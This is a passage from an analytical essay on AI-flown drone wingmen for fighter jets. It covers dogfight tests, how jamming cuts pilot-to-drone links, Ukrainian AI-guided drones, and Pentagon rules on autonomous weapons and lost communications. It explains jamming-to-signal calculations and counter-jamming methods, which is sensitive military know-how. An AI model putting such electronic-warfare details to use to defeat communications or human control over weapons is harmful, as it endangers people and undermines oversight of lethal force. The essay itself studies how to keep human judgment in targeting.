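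The next tests used a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. In September 2023 it flew a dogfight against a crewed F-16. Two safety pilots were aboard the X-62A but never had to take over. According to Moscioni, the jets met at over 1,200 miles per hour, which is probably their combined speed. Officials would not say which side won.

On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode for an hour in the front seat of the AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, as it flew against a crewed F-16. Tara Copp of the Associated Press watched the flight. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, Copp (2024) reported speeds above 550 miles per hour, turns at five times the force of gravity, and passes within 1,000 feet of the other jet. Kendall said afterwards that the contest was roughly even against a "very good"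 pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and that a less experienced pilot would have lost (Defense One, *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*). By then the X-62A had made about two dozen such flights, and some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots.

That is strong evidence that AI can fly a dogfight as well as a good pilot. According to Copp, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI with deciding whether to launch weapons, though he added that there would always be human oversight. But the flight didn't test the decision to launch. The AI knew which aircraft was its opponent, and it had no airliners or friendly jets to rule out, no rules of engagement to interpret and no jamming to cope with. An excellent pilot, whether human or software, can still be bad at judging whom to attack.

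Long-range tests are more relevant to drone wingmen. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew its Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. On the third flight, Centaur fought a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the targeting data and that an early-warning aircraft, which carries a large radar and helps direct other jets, supported both sides. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs they cut off the command data to test how Centaur performed without it. Centaur manoeuvred the jet, then signalled to the pilot when to fire a simulated missile.

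The pilot's role at the end is a little unclear, because Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* describes Centaur issuing "fire commands". The aircraft fired no real missile. Saab gave no score, though its chief innovation officer, who is also a test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. Cutting the command data made the test harder in a useful way, but it isn't the same as an enemy jamming the radar or the radio.

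In autumn 2026 Saab disclosed that it had also built its own AI agents and had been flying them on a Gripen E for about two years. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that one of them controlled the aircraft autonomously in long-range combat scenarios. According to *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (AIN, 2026), Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists that the agents were ready for operations and only had to be absorbed by the Swedish military, which could take "months, or single digits of years". Saab has a commercial interest in that claim, but two years of flights is much more than a demonstration.

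American tests have moved from perfect information towards real sensors. D'Urso (2026) reported in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that in April 2026 AI agents on the X-62A made 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, using an infrared search pod, which finds aircraft by their heat. The AI had to work from what its sensor detected, which answers one objection to AlphaDogfight. But according to Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, the target was a T-38 training jet, so it wasn't trying to hide, jam or shoot back as an enemy would. The X-62A had also yet to receive its planned modern radar.

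In July 2026 DARPA and the Air Force began flying ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM, which lets an AI agent control the flight and the sensors. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) explains that the pilot can hand control to the AI or take it back with one switch. This is the easiest kind of human supervision, because the supervisor sits in the aircraft and doesn't depend on a link that an enemy can jam. An F-22 pilot supervising four drones by radio has neither advantage.

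None of these tests required the AI to work out whether an unknown aircraft was a lawful target. A trial of that ability would mix crewed fighters, friendly drones and civil traffic, give the AI a set of rules, and compare its choices with those of pilots who had the same information. The existing tests support Kendall's view of how AI flies but provide almost no evidence for or against his view of how it chooses targets.

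### Flying the jet and choosing the target

In DARPA's description of the research programme behind AlphaDogfight, which Moscioni quotes, a human may set the overall strategy, select and rank the targets and choose the weapon, while the machine handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. A jet's path in a turning fight needs correcting many times a second, and software will do that better than a distant pilot with a tablet. Choosing a target at long range is less urgent, because an enemy fighter 80 km away will still be an enemy fighter ten seconds later.

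Software can also separate flying from firing. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a simulator for training AI in long-range combat. The AI issues instructions only for heading, altitude, speed and weapon release, and lower-level software turns these into movements of the aircraft. Because weapon release is a separate output, an engineer could let the AI fly the aircraft but require a person to approve each shot. Sun and Tan also describe long-range combat as a problem of incomplete information, planning far ahead and scarce missiles. A machine may turn out to be better at these hard problems, but they don't depend mainly on reflexes.

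The separation isn't perfect, because the way a drone flies affects how long the pilot has to decide. If a drone races towards an unknown contact and asks for permission at 10 km, the pilot has very little time before the aircraft meet. She may feel she has to say yes, since by then refusing puts the drone at risk. In principle she is still in charge, but the software has made most of the decision by choosing the approach.

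Designers could limit this with a rule that the drone must ask the pilot for a decision while there are still, say, 30 seconds to answer, and must turn away if no answer comes. At a closing speed of 600 m/s, the drone would have to ask at least 18 km before the point where it needs to fire. AI pilots already fly within simpler limits. The April 2026 tests of the X-62A included safety rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. On Kendall's flight, the AI pulled the jet back up each time it reached the 10,000-foot floor, he later told the Mitchell Institute.

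## What can jamming do to the link between a pilot and a drone?

The timings above assume that the pilot's answer reaches the drone. If an enemy jams the link, a faster decision doesn't help. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to guarantee a person some time to decide, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. But jamming can range from half a second of garbled signal to an hour of silence, and only the long silences force the choice that Petraeus and Flanagan had in mind, between a drone that fires alone and one that doesn't fire.

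### Jamming against signal

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver uses. The message still arrives, but the receiver can't pick it out, just as you can't make out someone talking across a loud bar. Whether the message gets through depends on the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the receiver, which engineers write as J/S.

Radio waves spread out as they travel, so in open air their power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter twice as far away sounds four times weaker. The course slides in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* derive the ratio from this rule. With the jamming on top, it comes to:

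J/S = (jammer's effective power ÷ pilot's effective power) × (pilot-to-drone distance ÷ jammer-to-drone distance)²

"Effective power" means the transmitter's power multiplied by how strongly its antenna concentrates that power towards the receiver. At a ratio of 1, the jamming and the signal are equally strong.

Suppose the jammer has 100 times the pilot's effective power. A jammer on a truck or large aircraft might well have that advantage over a fighter's small antenna. The table shows the ratio at the drone for several positions.

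| Pilot to drone | Jammer to drone | Jamming-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 200 km | 1 |
| 20 km | 80 km | about 6 |
| 20 km | 20 km | 100 |
| 100 km | 50 km | 400 |

In the top row, the pilot is ten times closer to the drone than the jammer is, and ten squared exactly cancels the jammer's hundredfold advantage. In the bottom row, the equipment is the same, but the pilot is twice as far from the drone as the jammer is, which makes the jammer's advantage four times bigger. To get the same effect from the top-row positions, the enemy would need a jammer 400 times as powerful, so the positions of the aircraft matter as much as the power of the transmitters.

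The middle rows show the link as the unknown aircraft from the earlier example approaches, assuming it carries such a jammer (a fighter's own jammer would probably be weaker) and the pilot stays 20 km behind her drone. The link is best at the start, when the pilot also has the most time to think, and gets steadily worse as the two aircraft get closer, which is another reason to approve targets early.

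A receiver can still work when the jamming is as strong as the signal. The Academy sets its cadets a problem in which a radio steers a missile 80 km away while a jammer with about 13 times the radio's effective power tries to interfere. The missile's receiver works as long as the signal is at least 6% as strong as the jamming. By the formula, the jammer has to come within about 72 km of the missile to block the signal.

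Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, argues that electronic warfare officers pay too much attention to the jammer's strength and too little to the distance between the two radios. He works through a case near the ground, where reflections make signals fade much faster than in open air. A jammer 4 km away cuts off two radios that are 3 km apart. The radios can "burn through" the jamming and regain contact by moving to within 2.5 km of each other. They also regain contact if they stay put and the jammer moves back to 5 km. Warrington warns that a jamming crew can report success when the radios have simply moved closer together. An enemy jamming a drone wingman has the same problem, because he can't easily check that the drone has stopped receiving its pilot's signals.

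A jammer works against the receiver, as David Adamy's textbook *EW 102* explains, so blocking both directions of a link takes enough jamming power at both ends. The drone's request goes to the pilot's receiver, and her approval goes to the drone's. In the bottom row of the table, a jammer 50 km ahead of the drone is 150 km from the pilot. If the drone transmits as strongly as she does, the jamming-to-signal ratio is about 44 at her end and 400 at the drone's. So she might receive the request, but her approval might not reach the drone. Warrington ranks a link that works in one direction as the second-best outcome for a jammer, but against a drone that needs permission to fire, it would work as well as blocking both directions.

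### A wingman nearby and a drone flown by satellite

Much of the worry about jamming comes from experience with drones like the MQ-9 Reaper, whose crews may sit thousands of kilometres away. According to DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator usually control each of these aircraft continuously, while a number of analysts watch the data it sends back. The commands and the data all go through a satellite.

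A geostationary satellite, which stays above one spot on the equator, is about 36,000 km up. If it and a jammer 200 km from the drone have equal effective power, the jammer's signal is 180 squared, or 32,400, times stronger at the drone. The link survives only because the drone receives through a dish that points at the sky. If the dish picks up signals from the side 10,000 times more weakly, the ratio drops to about 3. For a low-orbit satellite 600 km overhead, the ratio is only 9 before counting the dish's effect, but the dish has to follow the satellite across the sky.

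A drone wingman's link is much easier to maintain under jamming. The pilot may be 20 km away, and the drone's own software does the flying, so nobody has to send a stream of steering commands or watch continuous video.

The Air Force wants these drones partly so that pilots can stay farther from the enemy's missiles, but a pilot who drops back from 20 km to 100 km from her drone makes the jamming ratio 25 times worse. Her choice of a safe distance therefore also affects how well the drone receives her signal, and a claim that jamming will or won't cut the link is of little use unless it specifies that distance.

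### Protecting the link

Warrington says that most improvement in communications, and in jamming too, comes from better antennas. An antenna that receives mainly from one direction picks up more of the pilot's signal and less of everything else. A drone flying ahead of its pilot is ideally placed for this, with the pilot behind it and the jammer in front. If its antenna is 100 times less sensitive toward the jammer than toward the pilot, the worst ratio in the table falls from 400 to 4. However, the antenna has to stay pointed at the pilot while both aircraft turn, and it takes up room on a fairly small and cheap jet. It also stops helping if a second jammer gets behind the pilot, on the same line.

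Radios can also spread a message over many frequencies. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch frequencies together in a prearranged sequence, so a jammer that stays on one frequency interferes only for an instant at a time. The Academy's slides list the Army's SINCGARS radio, which hops 111 times a second between 30 and 88 MHz, and Link 16, the network that American and allied aircraft use to share what they detect.

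The other common method multiplies the message by a fast, random-looking code, which spreads it across a wide band. The receiver multiplies by the same code, which restores the message and spreads out the jamming. Spreading a signal to 100 times its width makes it roughly 100 times harder to jam. But in a band of fixed width, the radio can then carry only about a hundredth as much data, and both ends need the same secret code and well-matched clocks.

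An enemy can respond by jamming the entire band. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security for drones, says this takes immense power. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* explains that this is because only the jamming that falls inside the receiver's band interferes with the signal. A jammer that sweeps quickly across frequencies needs less power, but some data gets through between sweeps.

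The survey describes a smarter jammer that Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec built around the protocols of two ordinary remote-control systems. It worked at 2.4 times the distance of a sweeping jammer against one system and 5.7 times the distance against the other. Military radios are harder to predict because their sequence depends on a secret key. Warrington mentions another kind, the reactive jammer, which needs no key because it transmits as soon as it detects a signal.

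Distance limits the reactive jammer. If the pilot is 20 km behind the drone and the jammer is 80 km ahead of it, her signal travels 100 km to the jammer, and the jamming then travels 80 km back to the drone. That is 160 km more than the direct path, so the jamming arrives about half a millisecond late, even if the jammer reacts instantly. SINCGARS stays on each frequency for about nine milliseconds, so the jamming would still hit it, but a radio that hops several thousand times a second would already have changed frequency.

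A third aircraft can relay messages between the pilot and the drone. With the pilot 100 km from the drone and a relay halfway between them, the worse of the two hops has a ratio of 100, compared with 400 for the direct link. But this ties up an aircraft that could be doing something else, and the link is lost if the enemy shoots it down. Ukrainian units already do this on a small scale by fitting relay equipment to cheap drones, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

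The pilot could also transmit with more power. But she flies a stealth aircraft, and every transmission gives the enemy a chance to locate her. Pilots may well stay silent more often because of this risk than because of jamming. Jammers run the same risk, and the Academy's slides list weapons that home in on radio emissions as tools of electronic attack. A powerful jammer 50 km from a group of armed aircraft is a conspicuous target, and its crew might not want to leave it on for an hour.

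### How little an approval has to carry

A pilot's approval message must specify which contact she means, what she permits and when the permission expires, and it must include proof that she sent it. Sixteen bits can number 65,000 contacts, another 24 could cover the permission and its expiry, and 128 are plenty for a code that proves who sent the message. The total is 168 bits, or about 200 when rounded up, while watchable video takes roughly two million bits per second.

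If the pilot's radio spends one second sending those 200 bits instead of video, using the same power and band, it can put 10,000 times as much energy into each bit. Even at a ratio of 400, which would make the video unusable, each bit is then about 25 times stronger than the jamming once the receiver has decoded it, a comfortable margin.

So jamming that ruins a video link may leave an approval untouched. But the pilot also needs information on which to base that approval. A description of the contact (its position, speed, heading and the drone's estimate of what it is) also fits in a few hundred bits, while a picture might need 500,000. With the same safety margin, the link could carry that picture in roughly 40 seconds at a ratio of about 6, and in about 40 minutes at 400. Jamming can therefore leave the pilot with only a symbol and a label to look at well before it stops her from answering.

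Jamming also often blocks only some of the messages. Suppose a sweeping jammer blocks 90% of messages at random, and the pilot's radio repeats her approval ten times a second. The chance that at least one copy arrives is 88% within two seconds and 99% within four and a half. In the long-range example, delay didn't begin to matter until around 21 seconds. Repetition won't help against a jammer strong enough to block every copy, and it helps much less at close range, where even a two-second delay can lose the shot.

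*UAV Traffic Management* is stricter about brief losses. It calls a gap of more than a few seconds unacceptable for drones flying beyond their operator's sight, and far more critical for drones with little autonomy. It covers traffic management, where a drone that loses contact with its operator may hit something. It also notes that a more autonomous drone carries on with its mission during a gap, which is how a drone wingman ought to behave between messages.

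### DARPA's attempt to need fewer messages

The Pentagon was working on drones that need little communication well before anyone ordered a CCA. DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, which began in the mid-2010s, aimed to replace continuous remote control. Its manager, Jean-Charles Ledé, compared the drones to wolves that hunt in packs with minimal communication, and wanted one person to supervise a whole group (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cracking the Collaborative Autonomy CODE*). DARPA (2016) also wanted software that could be added cheaply to existing aircraft and cope with low-bandwidth or interrupted links.

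In 2018 DARPA tested the software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona with up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. After a human commander gave the drones their objectives, the testers cut communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The drones kept searching for targets and carrying out simulated attacks, including on targets that appeared unexpectedly (DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018)).

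In a final demonstration in February 2019, six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew four runs with up to 14 simulated aircraft. DARPA (2019) says they met their objectives even with communications and GPS off. Until then, a drone that lost contact would fall back on the last mission programmed into it. CODE drones could share information with each other and change the plan.

The tests show that a group of drones can keep working when the link fails. They are much weaker evidence about air combat, because the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that DARPA had in mind, the targets were virtual, and the programme was designed around moving targets on land and at sea. DARPA's announcements also give no count of how often the drones picked the wrong target. The Navy took over the software in 2019. By then Ledé was advising the Air Force's research laboratory on autonomy,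 so the Air Force had at least some of the experience in-house when it started work on drone wingmen.

### Ukraine under jamming

Petraeus and Flanagan base their argument about jamming on Ukraine, where it has been intense for years. The most common attack drone there is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small aircraft that an operator steers into its target by watching video from its camera. If the video cuts out, the operator can no longer see where the drone is going. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper, calls this dependence on a continuous link the "tether" and says that most uncrewed systems become useless once they lose it.

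Drone makers responded by automating the last stretch of the flight. The operator flies the drone towards the target and selects it on the screen, and software then tracks the target and steers. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that the software stores the target's appearance and can follow the target even when it moves. Both armies have been working on this since at least mid-2023.

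A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%, and that jamming was the main problem. He predicted a rate of around 80% with AI (The Christian Science Monitor). CSIS's March 2025 paper reported hit rates of 10% to 20% without automatic navigation and 70% to 80% with it, so one or two drones could do work that had taken eight or nine. It also reported that the software could lock on from about 1 km away on average in combat, and from 2 km in good conditions.

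These figures probably exaggerate how much of the gain comes from beating jammers. CSIS starts from a figure well below the one the official gave for most units, so the improvement might be closer to a doubling than a quadrupling. CSIS also says that the software makes up for unskilled operators. Its numbers come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment.

Still, the technology has spread quickly, which suggests that it works. Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones it built that year. One guidance module now costs $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV, according to RBC-Ukraine. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that automatic final guidance became common on short-range drones in 2025 and reached fixed-wing drones in 2026. The fixed-wing drones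 attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, and the guidance lets them hit even after the operator has lost contact. A pilot who goes by Mex described one such case to Reuters, a strike from 20 km on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it" (Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025)).

Valle wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (June 2026) that operators still fly the drones manually until they are near the target, and that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military. The Ukrainian defence ministry describes the same handover from operator to AI for long-range drones, which can also navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone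 strike system*, 2026). In September the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

Jamming has also led armies to keep human pilots in control by using fibre-optic drones. These unroll a thin glass cable as they fly and send video back through it, so there is no radio signal to jam and the operator can steer all the way to impact. Ukraine's National Guard has increased the share of fibre-optic drones it uses from about a fifth to 70% (Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*). Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had turned out far more effective than AI targeting, and a Ukrainian drone operator told the same outlet that the AI was "still raw" and struggled with moving vehicles. Axe's account of 2026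 is much more favourable to the AI. The cable also has limits, and War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reported that countermeasures were already in development.

The National Guard faces some of the heaviest jamming in the world, yet it has moved most of its drones to a system in which a person stays in control until the end. That choice is hard to reconcile with the argument, based on Ukraine, that the side waiting for human approval will lose.

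Kyiv offers better evidence that jamming can cut links altogether. On 2 December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, wrote that one "dome" of jamming over the city stops Russia's Shahed attack drones from navigating by GPS and another stops Russian operators from steering them by radio. The Shaheds that still get through guide themselves, and he said they were hitting the city practically "at random" (UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*). Attacks that day killed at least nine people. Beskrestnov has some interest in saying that the jammers work, since Ukraine depends on imported missiles to shoot down the remaining drones. If he is right, Russia's switch to self-guidance kept its attacks going but made them much less accurate. An attacker willing to hit a city anywhere can accept that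 loss of accuracy, but an air force trying to tell an enemy fighter from an airliner can't.

Jamming can also become less effective without any change to the human's role. Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate during 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, which researchers attributed to better satellite equipment (Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026)). This example concerns navigation signals rather than an operator's commands, but jammers and receivers compete over both in the same way.

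### From small drones to jets

An FPV drone attacks under nearly the worst conditions for its radio link. The Christian Science Monitor notes that jammers are now common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, so the drone often has to fly straight at one. If the operator is 10 km away and the jammer on the target has the same effective power as the operator's radio, the jamming that reaches the drone is 100 times as strong as the operator's signal when the drone is 1 km from the target, and 10,000 times as strong at 100 m. The drone is also close to the ground by then, where hills and buildings can block the operator's signal.

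If a drone wingman fires from 50 km away with its pilot 20 km behind it, the jamming signal it receives is 16 times as strong as the pilot's, even if the jammer is 100 times as powerful as her transmitter. Unlike an FPV drone, it doesn't have to fly up to its target, because it fires a missile. But at high altitude it has nothing to hide behind, and a jammer on the ground can reach it from as far as 400 km. Even so, the failure rates of FPV drones are a poor guide to how often a drone wingman would lose the link to its pilot.

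The Ukrainian solution also transfers less neatly to drone wingmen than it might seem to. Ukraine has mostly shown that automatic guidance onto a target a person has picked works under jamming, and radar-guided missiles already steer themselves this way. The argument about drone wingmen is over automatic target selection, and CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian forces were keeping engagement decisions with people.

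The nearest Ukrainian case to air combat is the interceptor drone. Maria Varenikova reported in The New York Times, in an article that JL (2026) reposted, that interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November 2025. This is air-to-air fighting, and AI did the final guidance. But a Shahed is slow, usually flies fairly straight and has nobody on board, so the software needed to do little more than follow it.

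Fibre-optic cable won't work for jets, which would have to tow it through hard turns at hundreds of metres a second. The closest substitute is a very narrow beam of radio waves or laser light between pilot and drone, which an enemy outside the beam can barely jam. But cloud blocks lasers, and both aircraft have to keep the beam on target while they manoeuvre.

The pace of change in Ukraine probably carries over to CCAs. Automatic guidance went from about one drone in 200 to widespread use in roughly two years, and each side kept finding ways to counter the other's radios. A CCA link that resists every known jammer in 2026 may be vulnerable by the time the aircraft enter service.

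Jamming can also keep the drone's radar from finding the target, an effect that the argument for autonomy tends to leave out. A radar pulse has to travel to the target and back, so its echo fades with the fourth power of the distance, while the jamming travels one way and fades only with the square. In a problem from the Academy's slides, the range at which a 1 kW radar should detect a particular aircraft works out to about 45 km. When the aircraft switches on a 20-watt jammer, that range drops to about 2 km.

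Real radars have defences that the classroom problem ignores, and they usually work on different frequencies from the data link, so an enemy could jam one without the other. But an enemy able to cut off the pilot has good reason to jam the radar too. If both are jammed, letting the drone decide for itself removes the wait for approval, but the drone still has a much worse idea of what it is shooting at. An infrared sensor like the one on the X-62A would help because radio jamming doesn't affect it, but on its own it gives a direction without a reliable distance. Several drones could work out the distance by comparing directions, but they would have to share those by radio.

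## Does losing the link remove human judgment?

When jamming cuts the link, a pilot can't give a drone wingman permission to fire. Petraeus and Flanagan argue that the side that waits for human approval will therefore lose. But a person can also give permission before the link fails. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the human decisions that matter come before launch, so losing the link afterwards doesn't undo them. His Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, so he knows the policy well and has some stake in defending it.

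Horowitz imagines a later-generation CCA flying in a war zone with orders to attack enemy bombers. When its software, which has passed the Pentagon's tests, identifies a bomber, the drone launches a missile without anyone approving the shot. In his view, the commander who sent the drone on that mission exercised the judgment and is responsible for the result. He admits that this is a harder case than a missile. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is. Enemy bombers over an ocean are a fairly clean case, although a big bomber can fly at about the height and speed of an airliner, so the software would need more than those to tell them apart.

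### Permission before the link fails

To authorize an attack in advance, such as when planning a patrol for the F-22 and its drone, a commander has to turn "attack the enemy" into conditions that software can check.

The order first specifies target types, such as four models of enemy fighter. The drone can recognise a model from clues such as the fighter's radar signals, and the software assigns a probability to each identification. So the commander also has to set a threshold, such as 95%, below which a contact counts as unknown.

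The commander draws a box on the map, with a floor and a ceiling, and tries to keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of it. Much of the identification then depends on location, because a contact in a place where only the enemy flies is probably an enemy. The drone has to know its own position accurately for this to work, though, and an enemy who jams the link will probably jam GPS too. A good inertial system, which works out the aircraft's position from its own movements, drifts by about 1.5 km in an hour, so a margin of a few kilometres should allow for the error.

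The permission also needs an expiry time, perhaps 14:30, or 20 minutes after the link fails. The commander can add a condition that the drone may fire only if the contact flies towards the F-22, points a targeting radar at it, or launches a missile. A stricter condition prevents more mistakes but gives the enemy a better chance of shooting first.

Finally, the commander has to choose what the drone does by default when its software can't tell whether a contact meets the conditions. An enemy can create such cases with decoys or by jamming the drone's radar. If the drone fires by default, it uses up its missiles on decoys, and if it holds fire, the enemy can protect its aircraft by confusing the software. Holding fire is safer for airliners and friendly jets, but it means prior authorization won't always let a jammed drone fire.

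A commander who sets these conditions makes real decisions, perhaps with a lawyer, a map and an hour to think, which is much more than the pilot gets. But the commander's decisions cover any aircraft that might meet the conditions, whereas a pilot who approves a shot decides about one particular aircraft.

### Missiles and mines

Other weapons also act after the last human decision. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile used under heavy jamming. After a commander has authorized the use of force and a pilot has fired, the missile switches on an AI-guided seeker and picks its target, and no one can overrule it. He thinks the only difference from today's AIM-120 is a smarter seeker.

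He is right that nobody can call back either missile, but how long a weapon acts alone also matters, because the person's knowledge goes out of date. The table shows how far a civilian craft could travel in that time, assuming an airliner's speed for the aircraft and 15 knots for a merchant ship. The missile is from the earlier long-range example and flew for 46 seconds.

| Weapon | Time in which no person can step in | Distance a civilian craft could travel |
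|---|---|---|
| Radar-guided missile fired from 60 km | 46 seconds | 12 km |
| Drone that loses its link for three minutes | 3 minutes | 45 km |
| Drone on patrol for an hour without a link | 1 hour | 900 km |
| Sea mine | 1 month | 20,000 km |

A pilot who fires the missile needs to know about airliners within about 12 km of its path, while a commander who authorizes an hour of attacks needs to know about every airliner within 900 km of the box, including some that haven't taken off yet. So the comparison with missiles supports short permissions much better than long ones.

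People have been authorizing weapons in advance to attack a type of target for at least thirty years. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, dates from the early 1990s, and Just Security notes that it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy's task is easier than a drone wingman's, because an air-defence radar reveals itself by transmitting.

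Laying a mine is like authorizing an attack in advance with most of the conditions missing. A simple contact mine is laid in a chosen place, but it has no expiry time and can't tell a warship from a ferry. Governments judged this inadequate in the Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines, which banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. That is a lost-link rule with an expiry time. The Pentagon's directive doesn't cover mines, so the Pentagon's acceptance of them under other policies is weak evidence of what it would accept from a drone.

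### The Pentagon's rules for a lost link

In 2012 the U.S. Department of Defense required engineers to design any semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", it would not choose and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected.

The drone could still attack a target that its pilot had selected before the link failed. Ukraine used a similar arrangement in June 2025, when its drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their own flight paths and carry on after losing the radio signal. Under the rule, a service that wanted a drone to choose its own targets when cut off could still seek approval for it as an autonomous weapon.

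The U.S. Department of Defense left this rule out of the 2023 directive. A drone that began choosing its own targets whenever the link failed would still need senior review unless an exemption applied, because it would have an autonomous mode. But the 2012 sentence told engineers what the drone had to do when the link failed, and now they have only general clauses to work from. Weapons must function as anticipated against enemies who take countermeasures, and the definition of "failure" lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes. The limits on time and area constrain the drone more, because if it can't ask its operator for more input, it has to break off an attack that would exceed them.

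The 2023 directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review. Each would let a drone wingman do something different.

| Exempt weapons | What a drone wingman could do without senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | Attack targets that its pilot selected, even after the link fails |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks | Shoot down a missile heading for the pilot's F-22 |
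| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles | Shoot down a missile heading for itself or for another drone |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment | Jam an enemy radar, with or without a link |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may reach further than the table suggests. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in his line-by-line commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), that this exemption is not limited to "local defense" against sudden or massed attacks, as the one for crewed vehicles is. It covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people, but Scharre counts aircraft as equipment, so an enemy fighter could qualify even with a pilot inside. On the wording alone, the Air Force would not need the senior review for a supervised drone that shoots at a distant fighter threatening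 another drone.

A drone that loses its link may no longer count as "supervised." The Pentagon defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let an operator step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, which nobody can do while the link is down. A lawyer for the Air Force could argue that the definition is about design, so a drone with a working radio qualifies even while an enemy is jamming it. But the exemptions depend on how the Air Force intends to use the weapon, and if it plans for a drone to defend itself while cut off, it isn't planning to supervise it. This stricter reading seems more natural, though the text doesn't settle the matter.

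An attack on listed types of aircraft under prior authorization fits none of the exemptions, so it needs senior review. Among other things, the reviewers must check that the design accounts for risks to aircraft that aren't targets. Scharre reads the requirement to stay within set limits of time and area as ruling out autonomous weapons with no such limits. If the enemy's countermeasures change substantially from those the reviewers considered, the weapon needs another review. That could happen often in a war where jammers change as fast as they have in Ukraine.

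The Air Force hasn't needed the reviews required by the Pentagon's 2023 directive for its drone wingmen, because it promises that a pilot will decide on each weapon release. When the Pentagon issued the directive, Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the reviews didn't cover experimental work, and the drone wingman programme was still experimental. The aircraft are now in production, so that exemption no longer applies, and a new autonomous mode would need a review.

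In wartime, the Pentagon could quickly waive the senior review. The 2012 directive required three senior officials to request a waiver jointly, and it didn't let them skip the legal review. Since 2023, any one of four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver, and the waiver clause no longer makes an exception for the legal review, although another part of the directive still requires one. Human Rights Watch (2023) recommends limiting the waivers and making the reviews transparent. It quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, so outsiders had no past cases for judging how strict the reviewers would be.

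### Three minutes without a link

Suppose the drone is 20 km ahead of its pilot when jamming cuts the link for three minutes. Two aircraft are 80 km in front of it, flying towards it at 300 m/s, and neither answers its friend-or-foe query. The pilot hasn't selected either as a target. The drone could respond in four ways, depending on the orders people gave it beforehand.

The drone could go home. Turning round takes about half a minute, during which the approaching aircraft close to roughly 70 km. If they all fly at the same speed as the drone, they get no nearer after that. Going home may also restore the link. Suppose the jammer is on one of the approaching aircraft and has 100 times the pilot's effective power, as in the earlier examples. When the drone turns, the jamming it receives is about 6 times as strong as her signal. Once it is 5 km from her, about a minute and a half after the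 link failed, her signal is twice as strong as the jamming. But if drones go home whenever they lose the link, an enemy can make them leave by switching on a jammer.

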